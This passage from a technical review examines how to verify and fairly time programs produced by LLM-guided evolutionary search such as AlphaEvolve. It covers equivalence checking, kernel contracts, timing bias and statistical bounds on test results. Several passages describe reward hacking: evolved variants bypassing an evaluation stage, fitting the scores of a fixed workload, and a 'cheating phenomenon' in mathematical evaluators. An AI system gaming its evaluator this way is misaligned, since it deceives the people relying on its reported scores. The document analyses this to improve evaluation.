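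Biberstein, Devietti and Naik (2026), in *The Output-Space Hypothesis*, work with a similar class of programs, but check one output position at a time, for all possible inputs. Their example is a real bug in an AI-written kernel. The kernel should add 64 numbers, but a loop ends early, so it adds only 32. The program then applies GELU, a function that is almost zero for strongly negative numbers. With the benchmark's usual random inputs, the full sum and the half sum are both strongly negative, so both outputs are close to zero. In a simulation of 400,000 output positions, the outputs differed by at most 0.0005, which is within the benchmark's tolerance of 0.01. The paper's tool, DIRIGO, writes the two outputs as formulas and uses a solver to look for inputs that make them differ, as sufficiently positive inputs do.

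Volta and DIRIGO both need fixed sizes. Other tools can prove that a change is safe for every size, but only if the change is algebraic. *Axon* (Kothari, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes an optimiser for Amazon's AI chips that makes such changes only if it can prove them safe. One such change lets the chip scale the rows of a matrix after a multiplication instead of before, so that it can calculate the scaling factors and the product in parallel. *TensorRight* (2025) proves rewrite rules of this kind for any number of dimensions as well as any size. Neither approach would help with the load balancer from *Barbarians at the Gate*, whose evolved version returns different assignments by design.

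### What each kind of speed-up assumes

When no tool can prove that a faster program is equivalent to the original, a reviewer can still look for the assumptions it depends on. Most speed-ups fall into a few types, and knowing the type helps the reviewer choose an input to test.

| Change | Typical assumption | An input that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Reordering or vectorising | The order of the steps doesn't matter | 100,000,000, then 1, then −100,000,000: in 32-bit arithmetic the sum is 0 in this order, but 1 if the 1 comes last |
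| Caching | The same request always has the same answer | The same product number, after its price has changed |
| Fixed sizes | Every row has 128 entries | A row with 96 entries |
| Lower precision | Values and totals stay small | 5,000 ones, whose running total stops at 2,048 in half precision |
| Approximation | Inputs stay where the error is small | An angle of 3 radians, if the program replaces sin *x* with *x* and returns 3 instead of 0.14 |
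| Dropped checks | Every input is well formed | A request for entry 1,001 of a list with 1,000 entries |

A test that restarts the program for each input will miss the caching problem, because the program never has an old answer to reuse. Errors that depend on input size often appear just beside round numbers, so *AutoKernel* includes matrix dimensions such as 1,023 and 4,097. *RESOLVE* (2026), which introduces another system for checking GPU kernels, draws its test inputs from ten families, including values that nearly cancel out, tied values, unusual lengths, and numbers at the point where rounding switches from one value to the next. Uniformly random data can miss all of these cases.

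An assumption is harmless if it holds on the whole domain. AlphaEvolve's biggest single gain in the encryption work came from removing a step that converted numbers to 8-bit integers, which cut the running time from 6.29 milliseconds to 3.35. The values were always between 0 and 255, and bfloat16, the 16-bit format already in use, stores every integer in that range exactly. An earlier step in the encryption method guarantees the range, so removing the conversion isn't specialisation. The removal would become a bug if someone later changed that earlier step to produce larger values, because bfloat16 rounds 257 to 256.

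Other assumptions affect only the speed. In the same project, AlphaEvolve restructured a loop so that the chip could reuse 3.51 megabytes of parameters from its fast memory, which cut the time from 10 milliseconds to 7.8. If the parameters were too large for that memory, the outputs would still be right, but the speedup might disappear. Gorantala and colleagues had a person review the best program before adding it to their library. They say that automatically checking whether the new code is equivalent to the old is an unsolved research problem. It is still unsolved for the kinds of code that tools such as Volta don't accept.

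Dropped checks are harder to judge because P may never have come with any guarantee about bad inputs. Veit proposes that every kernel that looks up entries by position should specify what it does with a position outside the list. It can raise an error, use the nearest valid position, return zero, or leave the result undefined, in which case the caller must check the position. Hardware behavior can't settle the question because it varies between chips. In a comparison Veit cites, about 1,700 invalid accesses raised errors on Nvidia and Intel chips but returned ordinary-looking values on an AMD chip.

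A dropped step can also affect valid inputs. Driscoll and colleagues give the example of a kernel that no longer clips values to a permitted range. Its outputs may look acceptable on test inputs that rarely leave the range, but the omission makes the whole model less accurate.

### A kernel with hard-coded dimensions

Suppose a kernel adds up each row of a table stored row by row in memory, and the search has fixed the row length at 128. If the rows have only 96 entries, the first total includes 32 numbers from the second row. The kernel reports no error, and the totals look plausible. The kernel is equivalent to P if the domain contains only rows of 128 entries, but incorrect if it allows rows of any length.

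A guard removes the problem:

```
if row length is 128:
    return fast_kernel(table)
else:
    return base_program(table)
```

This program is correct on both domains, although only some inputs run faster. If rows of 128 account for half of P's running time and the fast kernel is four times as fast, the whole job takes 0.5 + 0.5/4 = 0.625 of its former time, a speed-up of 1.6. The guard could instead raise an error for other lengths. The program would then no longer be equivalent to P on the wider domain, but it wouldn't silently return a wrong total.

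Without a guard, whether a kernel counts as correct depends on what its users believe about its domain, and often nobody has written those beliefs down. *Kernel Contracts*, from April 2026, proposes a small language for recording them. A contract has an identifier and lists the operations it covers. Its *precondition* defines which inputs are allowed, and its *postcondition* defines how the output must relate to a reference. The contract also specifies the reference, the tolerance, a test procedure, and the pattern of results that reveals a violation.

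One of Veit's examples is for FlashAttention-3, a fast attention kernel. Leaving out some parts, its rule for the size of the vectors that the kernel compares is:

```
contract C-FA3-SHAPE
    covers:     fused attention
    requires:   vector size is 64, 128 or 256,
                or the kernel raises DIMENSION_UNSUPPORTED
    violation:  size 96 gives a wrong output and no error
```

Under this contract, a kernel hard-coded for three sizes is acceptable as long as it rejects all others. Another contract in the same paper, C-CMP-03, covers kernels declared to work for a class of sizes, such as all multiples of 16. These kernels must meet their tolerance at every size in the class, and the test must include sizes that were not in the benchmark. The same code can therefore pass if it is declared for three sizes but fail if it is declared for all multiples of 16. A tester can distinguish stated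 specialisation from a hidden failure by checking the kernel against its declared class.

Contracts still need good tests. The test procedure for FlashAttention-3 tries sizes on either side of each supported one, such as 127 and 129, but leaves out 96, the contract's own example of a violation. Veit acknowledges that existing tools can verify simple clauses, such as those about sizes, but not numerical ones in general. Two kernels that each satisfy a contract may violate it when one feeds into the other, because their errors can add up.

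Benchmarks have started to state such assumptions too. *KernelShift* (2026) introduces 99 kernels whose definitions mark each dimension as either variable or constant, and give the value of each constant one. A program can then rely on those fixed sizes without hiding an assumption. *KernelBench-Verified* (2026) also accepts hard-coded sizes, but not shortcuts that rely on the particular values in the test data.

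Guards can also choose among many specialised kernels. *CAKE* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2026) separates tuning a kernel for one size from building a *dispatcher*, which chooses a kernel for each call. Its dispatched kernels for two common data-analysis methods ran 1.42 to 2.12 times as fast as before across more than 400 sizes. *ForgeStencil* (2026) tested whether such gains depend on the sizes used in tuning. Its programs update each point in a grid from the points around it, with separate branches for different grid shapes. On average, they were 4.11 times as fast as the best existing code on cubes that the tuning had covered well, and 4.04 times as fast on long slabs and thin blocks that it had not targeted. The weakest program's speedup fell from 3.42 to 2.70 times. Specialised branches can therefore remain fast on new sizes, though these figures don't show whether the outputs are right.

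### Half precision in place of single precision

Single-precision numbers use 32 bits and half-precision numbers use 16, so a kernel that switches to half precision moves half as much data. The smaller format stores only about three significant decimal digits, and its largest finite number is 65,504. The switch almost always makes a kernel fail if its outputs must be identical to the original's, but whether they fall within a tolerance depends on the domain.

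A variant that adds up a list one entry at a time in half precision returns 2,048 for a list of 5,000 ones. Half-precision numbers just above 2,048 are 2 apart, so 2,048 + 1 rounds back to 2,048. No value comes near the format's upper limit, and nothing signals an error. If the test lists contain random positive and negative numbers instead, the running total stays much smaller, and so do the rounding errors. The variant can therefore pass on those lists and still return less than half the correct sum for the list of ones.

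The usual remedy is to keep the entries in half precision but the running total in single precision. Veit's contract C-PRC-01 covers kernels described as doing this. The test uses inputs whose total is too large for half precision but fits in single precision. If a kernel actually keeps its total in half precision, the total gets stuck near 65,504. Veit also asks for the test itself to be tried on three kernels: one that returns only zeros, one that switches to half-precision totals for large blocks, and a correct one. The test is too weak if it cannot distinguish the last two.

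Veit argues that the tolerance should be chosen based on the number format, the sensitivity of the calculation and the accuracy that users need. Setting it to the error of an existing kernel would be circular, because that kernel would then pass by definition. In an example of attention with 8-bit numbers, the paper sets a relative tolerance of 0.005, although it puts the format's rounding error at 0.0625. It gives reasons why the final error should be smaller, but doesn't show the steps that lead to 0.005.

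A guard is also harder to write here than for row lengths, because the rounding error in a sum depends on all the entries and their order, while the length of a row is a single number that the program can look up. A cautious guard could use the length of the list and its largest entry to compute an upper bound on the error, and send the list to P if that bound is too large.

### Different answers with a higher score

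Prism, one of the programs examined in *AIChilles*, decides which GPU should host which language model. Its base program takes the models in order of demand and puts each one on the GPU currently under the least pressure, which is the demand from the GPU's models divided by the memory it has left for handling requests. OpenEvolve produced a variant that also considers each model's size and estimates the pressure after each possible placement. The variant often places models differently and scores higher on the benchmark.

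A specification is a better standard for this program than identical outputs, since nobody needs P's particular placement. It would require every model to be on a GPU with enough memory for it, and many placements satisfy that. Those placements can differ in quality, and a variant with a higher score than P can still be worse on some test cases. The score is 1 divided by the average, over all test cases, of the highest pressure on any GPU. Suppose that P leaves this pressure at 0.5 in each of two cases, while the variant leaves it at 0.2 in one and 0.6 in the other. The average is 0.5 for P and 0.4 for the variant, so P scores 2 and the variant scores 2.5. The variant still has a regression on the second case, because *q*′ < *q* there.

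The variant's running time also grows faster than P's. For *M* models and *G* GPUs, P takes on the order of *M* × *G* steps because it checks each GPU once per model. The variant takes on the order of *M* × *G*² steps because it also checks all the other GPUs for each one it considers. With ten times as many GPUs, P takes about ten times as long and the variant about a hundred times as long. On a large enough cluster, the variant exceeds any limit *F*ₜ the user sets. Whether that matters depends on the largest cluster in the input domain and on how quickly the system needs a new placement when demand changes.

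### Identical answers with quadratic memory

A variant can also return what P returns and still be a poor replacement. Suppose a search finds another way to sort the stock levels. For each item, the new program counts how many others have a lower level, plus any with the same level that came earlier in the list. That count is the item's position in the sorted list. The program makes all the comparisons at once and stores the results in an *n*-by-*n* table, where *n* is the length of the list. An array library can fill this table quickly, so on short lists the variant is much faster than a slow loop in Python.

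With one byte per comparison, a list of 1,000 items needs a table of 1 megabyte, which is small compared with the memory Python uses. A list of 100,000 items needs 10 gigabytes, although the stock levels take less than 1 megabyte. A proof that ignores memory would show that this program is equivalent to P for lists of every length. On a real machine, as lists get longer, the program eventually runs out of memory and crashes on a list that P can sort.

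## What the evaluators check and how they measure speed

During a search, a variant counts as correct if it satisfies a script that somebody wrote beforehand. OpenEvolve supplies the prompts, the model calls and the archive, but its users have to write the evaluation function, as *Learning to Solve and Optimize by Evolving Code* (2026) points out. That function gives each program a combined score between 0 and 1 and can return error messages for later prompts. Two teams could use the same base program and search system but apply very different standards.

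### AlphaEvolve's four computing results

Google DeepMind checked each of AlphaEvolve's four gains inside Google in a different way.

| Result | Inputs during the search | Held-out inputs | Check on outputs | Human review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job scheduling | Past workloads and capacity, replayed in a simulator | Recent workloads and capacity | Not needed, because the rule only ranks suitable machines | None described |
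| Matrix tiling | Half of the matrix shapes collected from users, on real TPUs | The other half | Not needed, because the multiplication code stays the same | None described |
| Arithmetic circuit | None described | None described | "Robust verification methods", not named | TPU designers confirmed the change |
| Attention code | Random inputs, for one model configuration | None described | Comparison with the unmodified code | Experts confirmed the final version for all possible inputs |

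The scheduling and tiling rules were easy to check because AlphaEvolve could change so little. Google's scheduler, Borg, first finds the machines that can run a job, and the evolved rule only ranks them. A bad rule could waste capacity, but it couldn't send a job to a machine without room. Google DeepMind describes both this rule and the tiling rule, which chooses tile sizes without changing the arithmetic, as correct by construction. For tiling, this holds only if the existing kernel is correct for every tile size the new rule might choose, including sizes the engineers' rule never picked.

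The held-out inputs tested whether the gains carried over to new cases. Google DeepMind tried the scheduling rule on unseen recent workloads before releasing it, and later measurements in the data centres agreed with the simulator. For the tiling rule, the published 23% speed-up is an average "across all kernels", with no separate figure for the unseen half of the shapes, so readers can't tell whether the rule did worse on them.

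The attention code needed the most checking because AlphaEvolve could edit the calculation itself. The evaluator compared every variant with the original on random inputs, which is also how KernelBench, a standard benchmark for AI-written GPU kernels, checks outputs. Experts then confirmed that the final version was correct for all possible inputs, though the white paper doesn't describe how.

### Google Cloud's three gates

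Google Cloud's *Logical architecture of an evaluation harness for AlphaEvolve* advises customers to divide their evaluators into three gates, called validation, verification and evaluation.

Validation looks for syntax errors and security violations without running the program's main logic. If a program fails, the script skips the other gates and returns a penalty such as minus one trillion. Verification runs the program in an isolated environment and applies unit tests, which check individual functions, and other tests of its behaviour. Evaluation measures whatever the customer wants to improve, such as speed or memory use. The script then sends Google's service an overall score, the separate scores and penalties, and text such as error logs.

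The guide recommends a penalty based on the share of tests a program passes, rather than a pass-or-fail check, so that a nearly correct program scores better than a hopeless one and the search can repair it step by step. Google Cloud's *AlphaEvolve API reference* likewise recommends continuous scores over yes-or-no ones. It also instructs customers to submit running times as negative numbers, because AlphaEvolve always maximises the score.

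Partial credit can let an incorrect program outrank a correct one. Suppose the overall score is minus the running time in milliseconds, minus 1,000 times the share of failed tests. The base program takes 40 milliseconds and passes all 200 tests, so it scores −40. A variant takes 25 milliseconds but loses 10 points for failing two tests, so it ranks higher with −35. To prevent this, each failed test must subtract at least 40 points, the most any program could gain over the base program by running faster, which means raising the factor from 1,000 to 8,000. A customer can also keep partial credit during the search and refuse to release any program that has failed a test.

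A sample submission in the API reference includes, as text feedback, a note that running time got 3% worse on a large dataset. The LLM can use such a note in later prompts, but the slowdown affects a program's rank only if the customer also includes it in a score.

### Simulators and combined scores

Cheng and colleagues chose computer systems for their experiments partly because they consider the results easy to check. For example, a script can confirm that a load balancer sends every request to a copy of the right service. They acknowledge that other programs, such as those that rewrite database queries, are harder to check. Most of their evaluators are simulators that replay recorded workloads. *Let the Barbarians In* says that for something as complex as a database, it is difficult to build a simulator that is accurate and takes little compute to run.

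To prevent overfitting, Cheng and colleagues recommend varied workloads that include edge cases. To guard against programs that exploit the evaluator, they recommend combining several measures, such as correctness, efficiency and robustness, and adding adversarial tests. In one of their own projects, the programs were supposed to detect failures in a group of cooperating LLMs, but some variants scored well by bypassing a stage of the evaluation.

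Their own case studies follow this advice only in part. One evolved a policy for using spot instances, cloud machines that cost 60% to 90% less than usual but can be taken back by the provider at any time. The policy decides when to use them and when to pay full price, and it was valid only if every job met its deadline. To limit overfitting, the search used only 30% of the recorded traces for each configuration. However, the reported average improvement of 7% over the best published policy was measured on all the traces, including that 30%. A proper held-out test would have reported results for the other 70% alone, where the improvement could be smaller. For example, an improvement of 10% on the traces used in the search and 5.7% on the others would still average 7%.

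Another case study shows how much can depend on the formula for a combined score. The program reorders the rows and columns of a table before an LLM reads it, so that neighbouring rows begin with the same text and the LLM can reuse earlier work. The score is

0.5 × *h* + 0.5 × 1/(1 + *t*),

where *h* is the share of text the LLM can reuse and *t* is the running time of the reordering program. If *t* falls from 3 seconds to 1, the score rises by 0.125. The program could therefore lose 25 percentage points of reuse and still break even. If the evaluator measured *t* in minutes, the same change in speed would make up for a loss of only about 3 points. In this case OpenEvolve found a program that was about three times as fast with similar reuse, so the trade-off did no harm. Cheng and colleagues say they struggled to decide how to weigh balance against speed for their load balancer, and they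 suggest that future systems could learn such preferences by asking researchers to choose between pairs of programs.

### Salesforce's pipeline for business software

Salesforce, a business-software company, built *CodeEvolve* (2026) by extending OpenEvolve to speed up its own Java code and programs in Apex, its platform's programming language. This system is different from the 2025 framework of the same name. Salesforce's CodeEvolve uses recordings of the running software to find functions that take up a lot of time, and lets the search edit only those.

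A Java variant must compile and pass its unit tests. It then goes through performance tests, static analysis (which examines code without running it), and a review by an LLM. Apex variants go through a syntax check, tests in an isolated environment, a review by an LLM, and a check against governor limits, which cap the resources a program may use on Salesforce's platform. The thresholds rise from 0.5 to 0.75 and then 0.9 at successive stages. The LLM review has a weight of only 0.1, which makes sense because the reviewing LLM can make the same mistakes as the LLM that wrote the code. If a variant fails to compile or fails a test, another LLM agent tries to repair it before it can enter the population.

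Salesforce also tested the effect of removing partial credit. Over 20 iterations on Apex code, unmodified OpenEvolve produced an average of 7.9 programs that passed every unit test. When the system kept only such programs, that number rose to 9.75 and the average score of all programs rose from 0.65 to 0.85. The best score hardly changed, rising from 0.9415 to 0.9419. When Salesforce also added the repair agent and better prompts, 19.5 of 20 programs passed, and the best score was 0.9495.

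For Java, the performance tests replay real production traffic in a sandbox. This is more realistic than random data, but it covers only the requests users made while Salesforce was recording. The paper reports an average speed-up of 15.22 times across seven functions. One function that became 90.34 times as fast raises this average well above the median of 1.85, which better reflects the typical gain. That function's old code searched through one list again for every entry in another, and the new code uses a hash set, which can find an entry without going through the others. The size of the speed-up depends on how long the lists in the recorded traffic are. With 1,000 entries in each list, the change replaces about a million steps with about 2,000, but with three entries in each, it replaces nine steps with six, and the time taken to build the hash set could cancel the gain.

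### Tests for encrypted calculations

In the encryption project, Gorantala and colleagues tested code for two methods of calculating with encrypted data. For one, called TFHE, the evaluator encrypts random inputs, runs the evolved code on them, decrypts the results and compares them with the expected answers. It also tests individual parts of the code. A variant can pass these tests even if its encrypted values differ from the original's, as long as they decrypt correctly.

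An encryption program must be secure as well as correct, and it must stay correct over long calculations. Encrypted values contain random noise that grows with each operation, and too much noise makes decryption fail. Gorantala and colleagues therefore added a test with a long chain of operations to catch settings that work only for short calculations. Whenever the search changed the encryption settings, the evaluator also checked that they still provided the standard 128-bit level of security. Otherwise, the search could have made the program faster by weakening the encryption, and the program would still have passed every test of its answers.

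For the other method, CKKS, the evaluator used a hidden set of encrypted inputs with known encrypted outputs. Hiding the answers makes it hard for the LLM to copy them into the program. But every variant had to pass the same tests to survive, so the tests influenced which variant won and don't count as a held-out workload. There was no automatic equivalence check, so the final safeguard was a person's review of the winning program.

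### Why evaluators stay small and cheap

Evaluating 1,000 variants one after another takes about 17 hours if each evaluation takes a minute, and six weeks if each takes an hour. Each iteration of the load-balancer search took about a minute, including the calls to the LLM. By default, Google's cloud service stops a search after 100 programs or 24 hours. It allows up to 100,000 programs, but it also limits a search to seven days and 30 programs at a time, so evaluating all 100,000 is possible only if each takes no more than three minutes on average.

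Thorough tests usually take more than a few minutes. *From Token Bills to Benchmark Weeks* (2026), on the automated design of data systems, warns that testing different numbers of threads, mixes of requests and types of failure can make one iteration take hours and a whole search take weeks. Cheng and colleagues estimate that a search with slow, expensive evaluations could take months or years and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

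More hardware helps only to some extent. Gorantala and colleagues used 100 TPU chips to evaluate many variants at once. But if each evaluation takes a day, the search still has to wait a day to build on a result, unless the evaluation itself is split across several machines.

A staged evaluation, or *cascade*, can save a lot of time. Suppose a quick test takes 10 seconds and a full test takes 10 minutes. Running the full test on 1,000 variants takes 167 hours. If the quick test comes first and only 5% of variants pass it, the total is 11 hours. Cheng and colleagues suggest a longer cascade for computer systems that starts with a rough cost formula, then uses increasingly detailed simulators, and finishes on the real system.

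However, the early stages of a cascade can reject good programs. If the quick test had used lists of three entries, Salesforce's hash set might never have reached a test with long lists. The early stages also strongly influence the search, because they decide which programs can become parents.

Some searches skip the full evaluation for most variants and rank them by a *proxy*, a measurement that takes less compute and should predict the full score. In machine learning, a proxy might be a short training run on part of the data. Baskaran, Hebbar and colleagues write in *Adaptive Proxy Evaluation for Autonomously Improving ML Agents* that weak proxies promote candidates that look good early and fail later, while strong ones take too much compute to run on every candidate. They also warn against letting each candidate define its own evaluation, because the resulting scores aren't comparable.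 Their solution is a separate layer that evaluates all the candidates and adapts the proxy during the search.

A proxy only needs to put programs in the right order, not predict their exact scores. If three programs take 100, 80 and 60 seconds on the full workload, a proxy on which they take 10, 9 and 5 seconds ranks them correctly. LEVI, another framework like AlphaEvolve, builds a "rank-preserving proxy benchmark" from an initial round of programs, according to *Stronger Search Architectures Can Substitute for Larger LLMs for AlphaEvolve*. But the proxy may misrank programs of a different kind that the search finds later. If the initial programs all slow down in the same way on large inputs, a few small inputs will rank them correctly, but may misrank a later program that scales differently. Running the full evaluation on the finalists would show whether the program with the best proxy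 score is the best of them, but it can't recover a better program that was rejected earlier because of its proxy score.

### How to time a program fairly

The first run of a program is often slower than later ones. Java, for example, interprets code at first and compiles the most heavily used parts as the program runs. Memory caches, which hold recently used data, also don't yet contain the data the program needs. Evaluators therefore usually begin with a few untimed runs, called *warm-up*. Gorantala and colleagues likewise left compilation out of their measurements and took the kernel's running time from detailed traces of the chip's activity. Leaving out these startup delays is sensible for a kernel that compiles once and runs millions of times, but not for a program that starts afresh with every request, since every request goes through the slow first run.

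To time a GPU kernel, the evaluator has to wait for all the GPU's work to finish before it reads the clock. This extra step is called *synchronisation*. When a Python program starts a kernel, it usually continues without waiting for the GPU, so a timer that stops immediately after the call might show 0.01 milliseconds for a kernel that takes 5. Without synchronisation, a variant could seem faster just because it does more of its work after the timer has stopped.

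Even a warmed-up program takes a slightly different time on each run, because other programs compete for the machine and chips slow down when they get hot. An evaluator can reduce this noise by repeating the measurement and taking the median, which one unusually slow run hardly affects. Alternating between runs of the base program P and the variant also helps. If an evaluator times P in the morning and the variants in the afternoon, when the machine is cooler or less busy, all the variants will look faster relative to P than they really are. Running P and the variants on different chips can also skew the comparison, even if the chips are the same model.

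The comparison should use the same inputs, compiler settings and number format for both programs, unless the change of format is the improvement under test. It also needs a competent baseline, since the load balancer's speed-up was 146 times against one baseline and about five times against another. Gorantala and colleagues' results contain a smaller discrepancy. They list a step called blind rotation at 9.4 milliseconds before the search and 3.5 after it, a speed-up of 2.69 times, but they report 2.85. That figure fits the starting time of 10 milliseconds that they use for the first optimisation in the same list.

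An evaluator also has to time the right piece of code. Gorantala and colleagues first tried to speed up individual operations, such as multiplying polynomials, but this didn't make the complete calculation faster. Moving data between parts of the system can take up the time that a faster operation saves. They then evolved a larger piece of code and scored it by how long it took to run a complete operation called bootstrapping. That time fell from 10 milliseconds to 5.6.

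### The luckiest of 1,000 timings

Careful timing of each variant isn't enough if the search then picks the fastest of many noisy measurements. Suppose a search produces 1,000 variants that are all exactly as fast as P, and the evaluator times each one once. Let the true running time be *T*, and let the noise follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2%. The measured time of variant *i* is then

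*t*ᵢ = *T* × (1 + 0.02 × *z*ᵢ),

where *z*ᵢ is a random number from the standard normal distribution. The lowest of 1,000 such numbers is −3.24 on average. The best variant will therefore seem to take 0.02 × 3.24 = 6.5% less time than P, although the search has achieved nothing.

| Equally fast variants | Expected lowest *z* | Apparent saving of the best |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | −1.54 | 3.1% |
| 100 | −2.51 | 5.0% |
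| 1,000 | −3.24 | 6.5% |
| 10,000 | −3.85 | 7.7% |

Real timing noise isn't quite normally distributed. Interruptions can make a run much slower, but nothing makes it much faster than usual, so the luckiest measurement may be less extreme than the table suggests. The error is still in the same direction, and it matters most for small gains. Noise of 2% can't explain why the encryption code runs 2.5 times as fast, but it could easily explain a reported gain of 5%.

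Lucky timings also mislead the search while it is running. If the archive contains a program with a lucky time of 0.935*T*, a later variant that really is 3% faster has only about a 4% chance of beating that record in a single measurement. The search may then discard the real improvement and keep building on the program with the lucky time.

The evaluator could time every variant more often. Averaging 25 runs per variant reduces the noise from 2% to 0.4%. Among 1,000 equally fast variants, the one with the lowest measured time would then appear to save 1.3% instead of 6.5%. This takes 25 times as long and still doesn't remove the bias.

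Re-timing the winner removes this bias and takes little time. The winner's first measurement was low because the search selected it for being low. A fresh measurement played no part in the selection, so its noise is as likely to be positive as negative, and its expected value is *T*. In this example, the 6.5% gain would disappear. Timing the winner and P 25 more times each, alternating between them, gives the difference with a standard error of about 0.6%. Including the original timings in the new average would bring back some of the bias.

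If the engineer re-times ten finalists and then reports the fastest, the new timings have also been used to select the winner. With ten equally fast finalists and 25 runs each, the winner would again look about 0.6% faster than it is. Another set of runs of the winner alone gives an unbiased estimate of its speed on the test inputs.

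## Why passing a fixed workload is weak evidence of correctness

Careful timing can establish how fast a winning program runs on the test inputs. It reveals nothing about whether the program returns the right answers on other inputs, and a perfect score on the tests reveals less about this than it seems to. The argument has four premises:

1. The workload covers only a small part of the input domain.
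2. The search receives the test results and uses them to produce new variants.
3. The search keeps whatever raises the score, however the program achieves it.
4. The score doesn't protect properties that it doesn't measure.

If all four premises hold, a variant can pass every test and still fail on many valid inputs. Its perfect score is also weaker evidence of correctness than the same score from a program whose author never saw the tests. The variant may still be correct, and the premises hold to different degrees in different projects.

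### A sum that drops the remainder

Suppose that P adds up an array of *n* numbers one at a time. A search finds a variant that adds them in blocks of 32, which suits hardware that can add many numbers at once:

```
total  = 0
blocks = n divided by 32, rounded down
for each block:
    total = total + sum of the 32 numbers in the block
return total
```

If *n* isn't a multiple of 32, the variant leaves out the numbers after the last full block. For an array of 1,000 ones, it adds 31 blocks and returns 992. For an array of 20 ones, it returns 0.

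The evaluator's workload consists of arrays of 1,024 random positive numbers. Because 1,024 is a multiple of 32, these arrays never leave a remainder, and the variant would pass a million such tests. But it returns the wrong sum for the 992 lengths from 1 to 1,024 that are not multiples of 32. Even if the evaluator tried other lengths, a loose tolerance would hide some of these errors. At length 1,000, for example, the variant omits only 8 numbers, so its sum is typically within 1% of the correct one.

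More tests of the same kind wouldn't help, but an evaluator that picked lengths at random from 1 to 1,024 would have a 97% chance of catching the bug on its first test. With two tests, it would miss the bug only about once in 1,000 attempts.

The first premise doesn't separate good workloads from bad ones, because it is true of almost every program. Even two 32-bit numbers have far too many combinations to test. A small workload can still be adequate if each test represents many inputs that the program treats in the same way. The random arrays differ only in their values, but whether this bug appears depends only on the array's length.

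Georgiev and colleagues report a similar gap in one of their mathematical experiments. The problem, from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, is to place as few rectangular tiles as possible on an *n*-by-*n* grid so that exactly one square in each row and column stays uncovered. Their prompt asked for a construction that works for every *n*, but their evaluator tested only perfect squares, so results for other sizes could not affect the score. Only 45 of the sizes from 1 to 2,025 are perfect squares. For those sizes the minimum is *n* + 2√*n* − 3, or 45 tiles when *n* is 36, and AlphaEvolve found programs that achieve it. When Georgiev and colleagues ran one of these programs on all sizes, it was optimal for some of the others but inconsistent overall.

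Testing a mixture of sizes doesn't always reveal such a weakness. In another experiment, programs had to arrange *n* thin triangles so that together they covered as little area as possible, and were scored on their average over small and large values of *n*. Some programs did well when *n* was a power of two but noticeably worse when it was just above a power of two, because they placed the extra triangle far from the rest. Georgiev and colleagues noticed these jumps when they looked at the results for each size, and changed the prompt to reduce them.

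Passing a workload is stronger evidence of correctness when production inputs resemble that workload. If every array in production has 1,024 entries, the block-sum variant is a correct replacement for P there, and a guard on the length would keep it safe if that changed. Drawing the workload from production traffic, as Salesforce did, makes the resemblance more likely, but a new customer may still send arrays of 1,000 entries.

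Rare inputs are a problem even if the program's workload stays the same. A program that handles 10 million requests a day and fails on one in 10,000 gives 1,000 wrong answers a day. Amrollahi, Karimi and colleagues, in *AI Coding Benchmarks Need Proofs, Not Just Tests*, calculate that a program with this failure rate has about a 90% chance of passing 1,000 random tests.

### What a run of passed tests shows

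Their calculation assumes that the tests are independent random draws from one distribution of inputs. A program that fails on a share *p* of those inputs then passes *n* tests with a probability of (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this probability to 5% and solving for *p* gives an upper bound on the failure rate of a program that has passed all *n* tests:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

A 95% upper bound on the failure rate usually means that a program with a higher rate would have had less than a 5% chance of passing the whole workload.

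| Tests passed | Bound for one program | Bound for 1,000 programs fixed in advance |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 86% |
| 200 | 1.5% | 4.8% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 1.0% |

The bound for one program is too optimistic if a search picks the winner from many candidates. Suppose 1,000 variants each fail on 45% of inputs. Each has a 5% chance of passing five tests, so about 50 will pass, and the search can choose the fastest of those.

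A *union bound* corrects for this. The chance that at least one of 1,000 bad variants passes is at most 1,000 times the chance for a single one. To keep the total at or below 5%, we limit each variant's chance to 0.005%, so the formula becomes 1 − 0.00005^(1/*n*). With five tests, the resulting bound is almost useless. The correction is practical with many tests, since about 3,300 tests give all 1,000 variants the same 0.3% bound that 1,000 tests give a single program.

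Neither bound applies to inputs that the tests could never have included. The block-sum variant never fails on arrays of 1,024 numbers, so the bounds are correct for that distribution, but they don't limit its failure rate on arrays of 1,000. Amrollahi and colleagues point out that a program can behave correctly on every input in a finite test suite and return a forbidden value on any input outside it.

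Repeating a fixed workload doesn't increase *n* either. If an evaluator runs the same 200 lists in each of 1,000 rounds, it performs 200,000 tests on only 200 inputs. A deterministic program that has sorted a list correctly once will do so again. Repetition helps measure running time and test programs whose results depend on chance or on the order in which parallel tasks finish, but it provides no evidence about other lists. Even the bound for *n* = 200 assumes that the lists were drawn at random, so it doesn't apply if an engineer chose them by hand. Hand-picked tests can be better than random ones at catching known types of error, but they don't provide an estimate of the failure rate.

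The union bound also requires the 1,000 variants to be fixed before anyone draws the tests, but in an evolutionary search, variant 500 depends on how earlier variants did on the same tests. As an extreme example, suppose a program has to answer yes or no to each of 100 test inputs, and the evaluator reports only how many answers are right. The first variant always answers yes and gets about 50 right. The next variant counts its calls to recognise the first input and answers no to that one. The search keeps this change if the score rises and discards it if the score falls, then moves on to the second input.

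After at most 100 changes, the program gets every test right. It still has no method for answering the question, and on new inputs it will do no better than guessing. By contrast, if someone had written 101 guessing programs before drawing the tests, the chance that any would get all 100 right would be at most 101 in 2¹⁰⁰, which is practically zero. The search obtained the answers through the scores, although no variant had access to the answers themselves.

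An evolved program can fit a fixed workload too closely without memorising its inputs outright. Selection keeps a threshold that happens to suit the stored inputs, because it raises the score, and may discard one that suits the wider domain. The constants in FunSearch's bin-packing rules could have arisen this way.

A bound exists for adaptive searches, but it requires far more tests. If the evaluator returns only "pass" or "fail", the search can continue in two ways after each result. Over 1,000 rounds it could reach up to about 2¹⁰⁰⁰ different variants, even if its random choices are fixed in advance, and a union bound has to cover them all. Showing that the failure rate is below 1% then takes about 69,000 random tests instead of about 1,000. Numerical scores and error messages allow many more than two branches per round. This is a worst case, and most searches probably use little of that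 freedom, but the final score doesn't show how much they used. If an engineer tests only the winner on fresh inputs after the search stops, the ordinary bound for one program applies again.

### Loopholes in mathematical evaluators

Selection by score also rewards programs that exploit a flaw in the evaluator. Georgiev and colleagues saw this in several experiments and call it a "cheating phenomenon". Their cases are informative because mathematicians had already proved limits for some of the problems, so any score beyond the limit had to be false.

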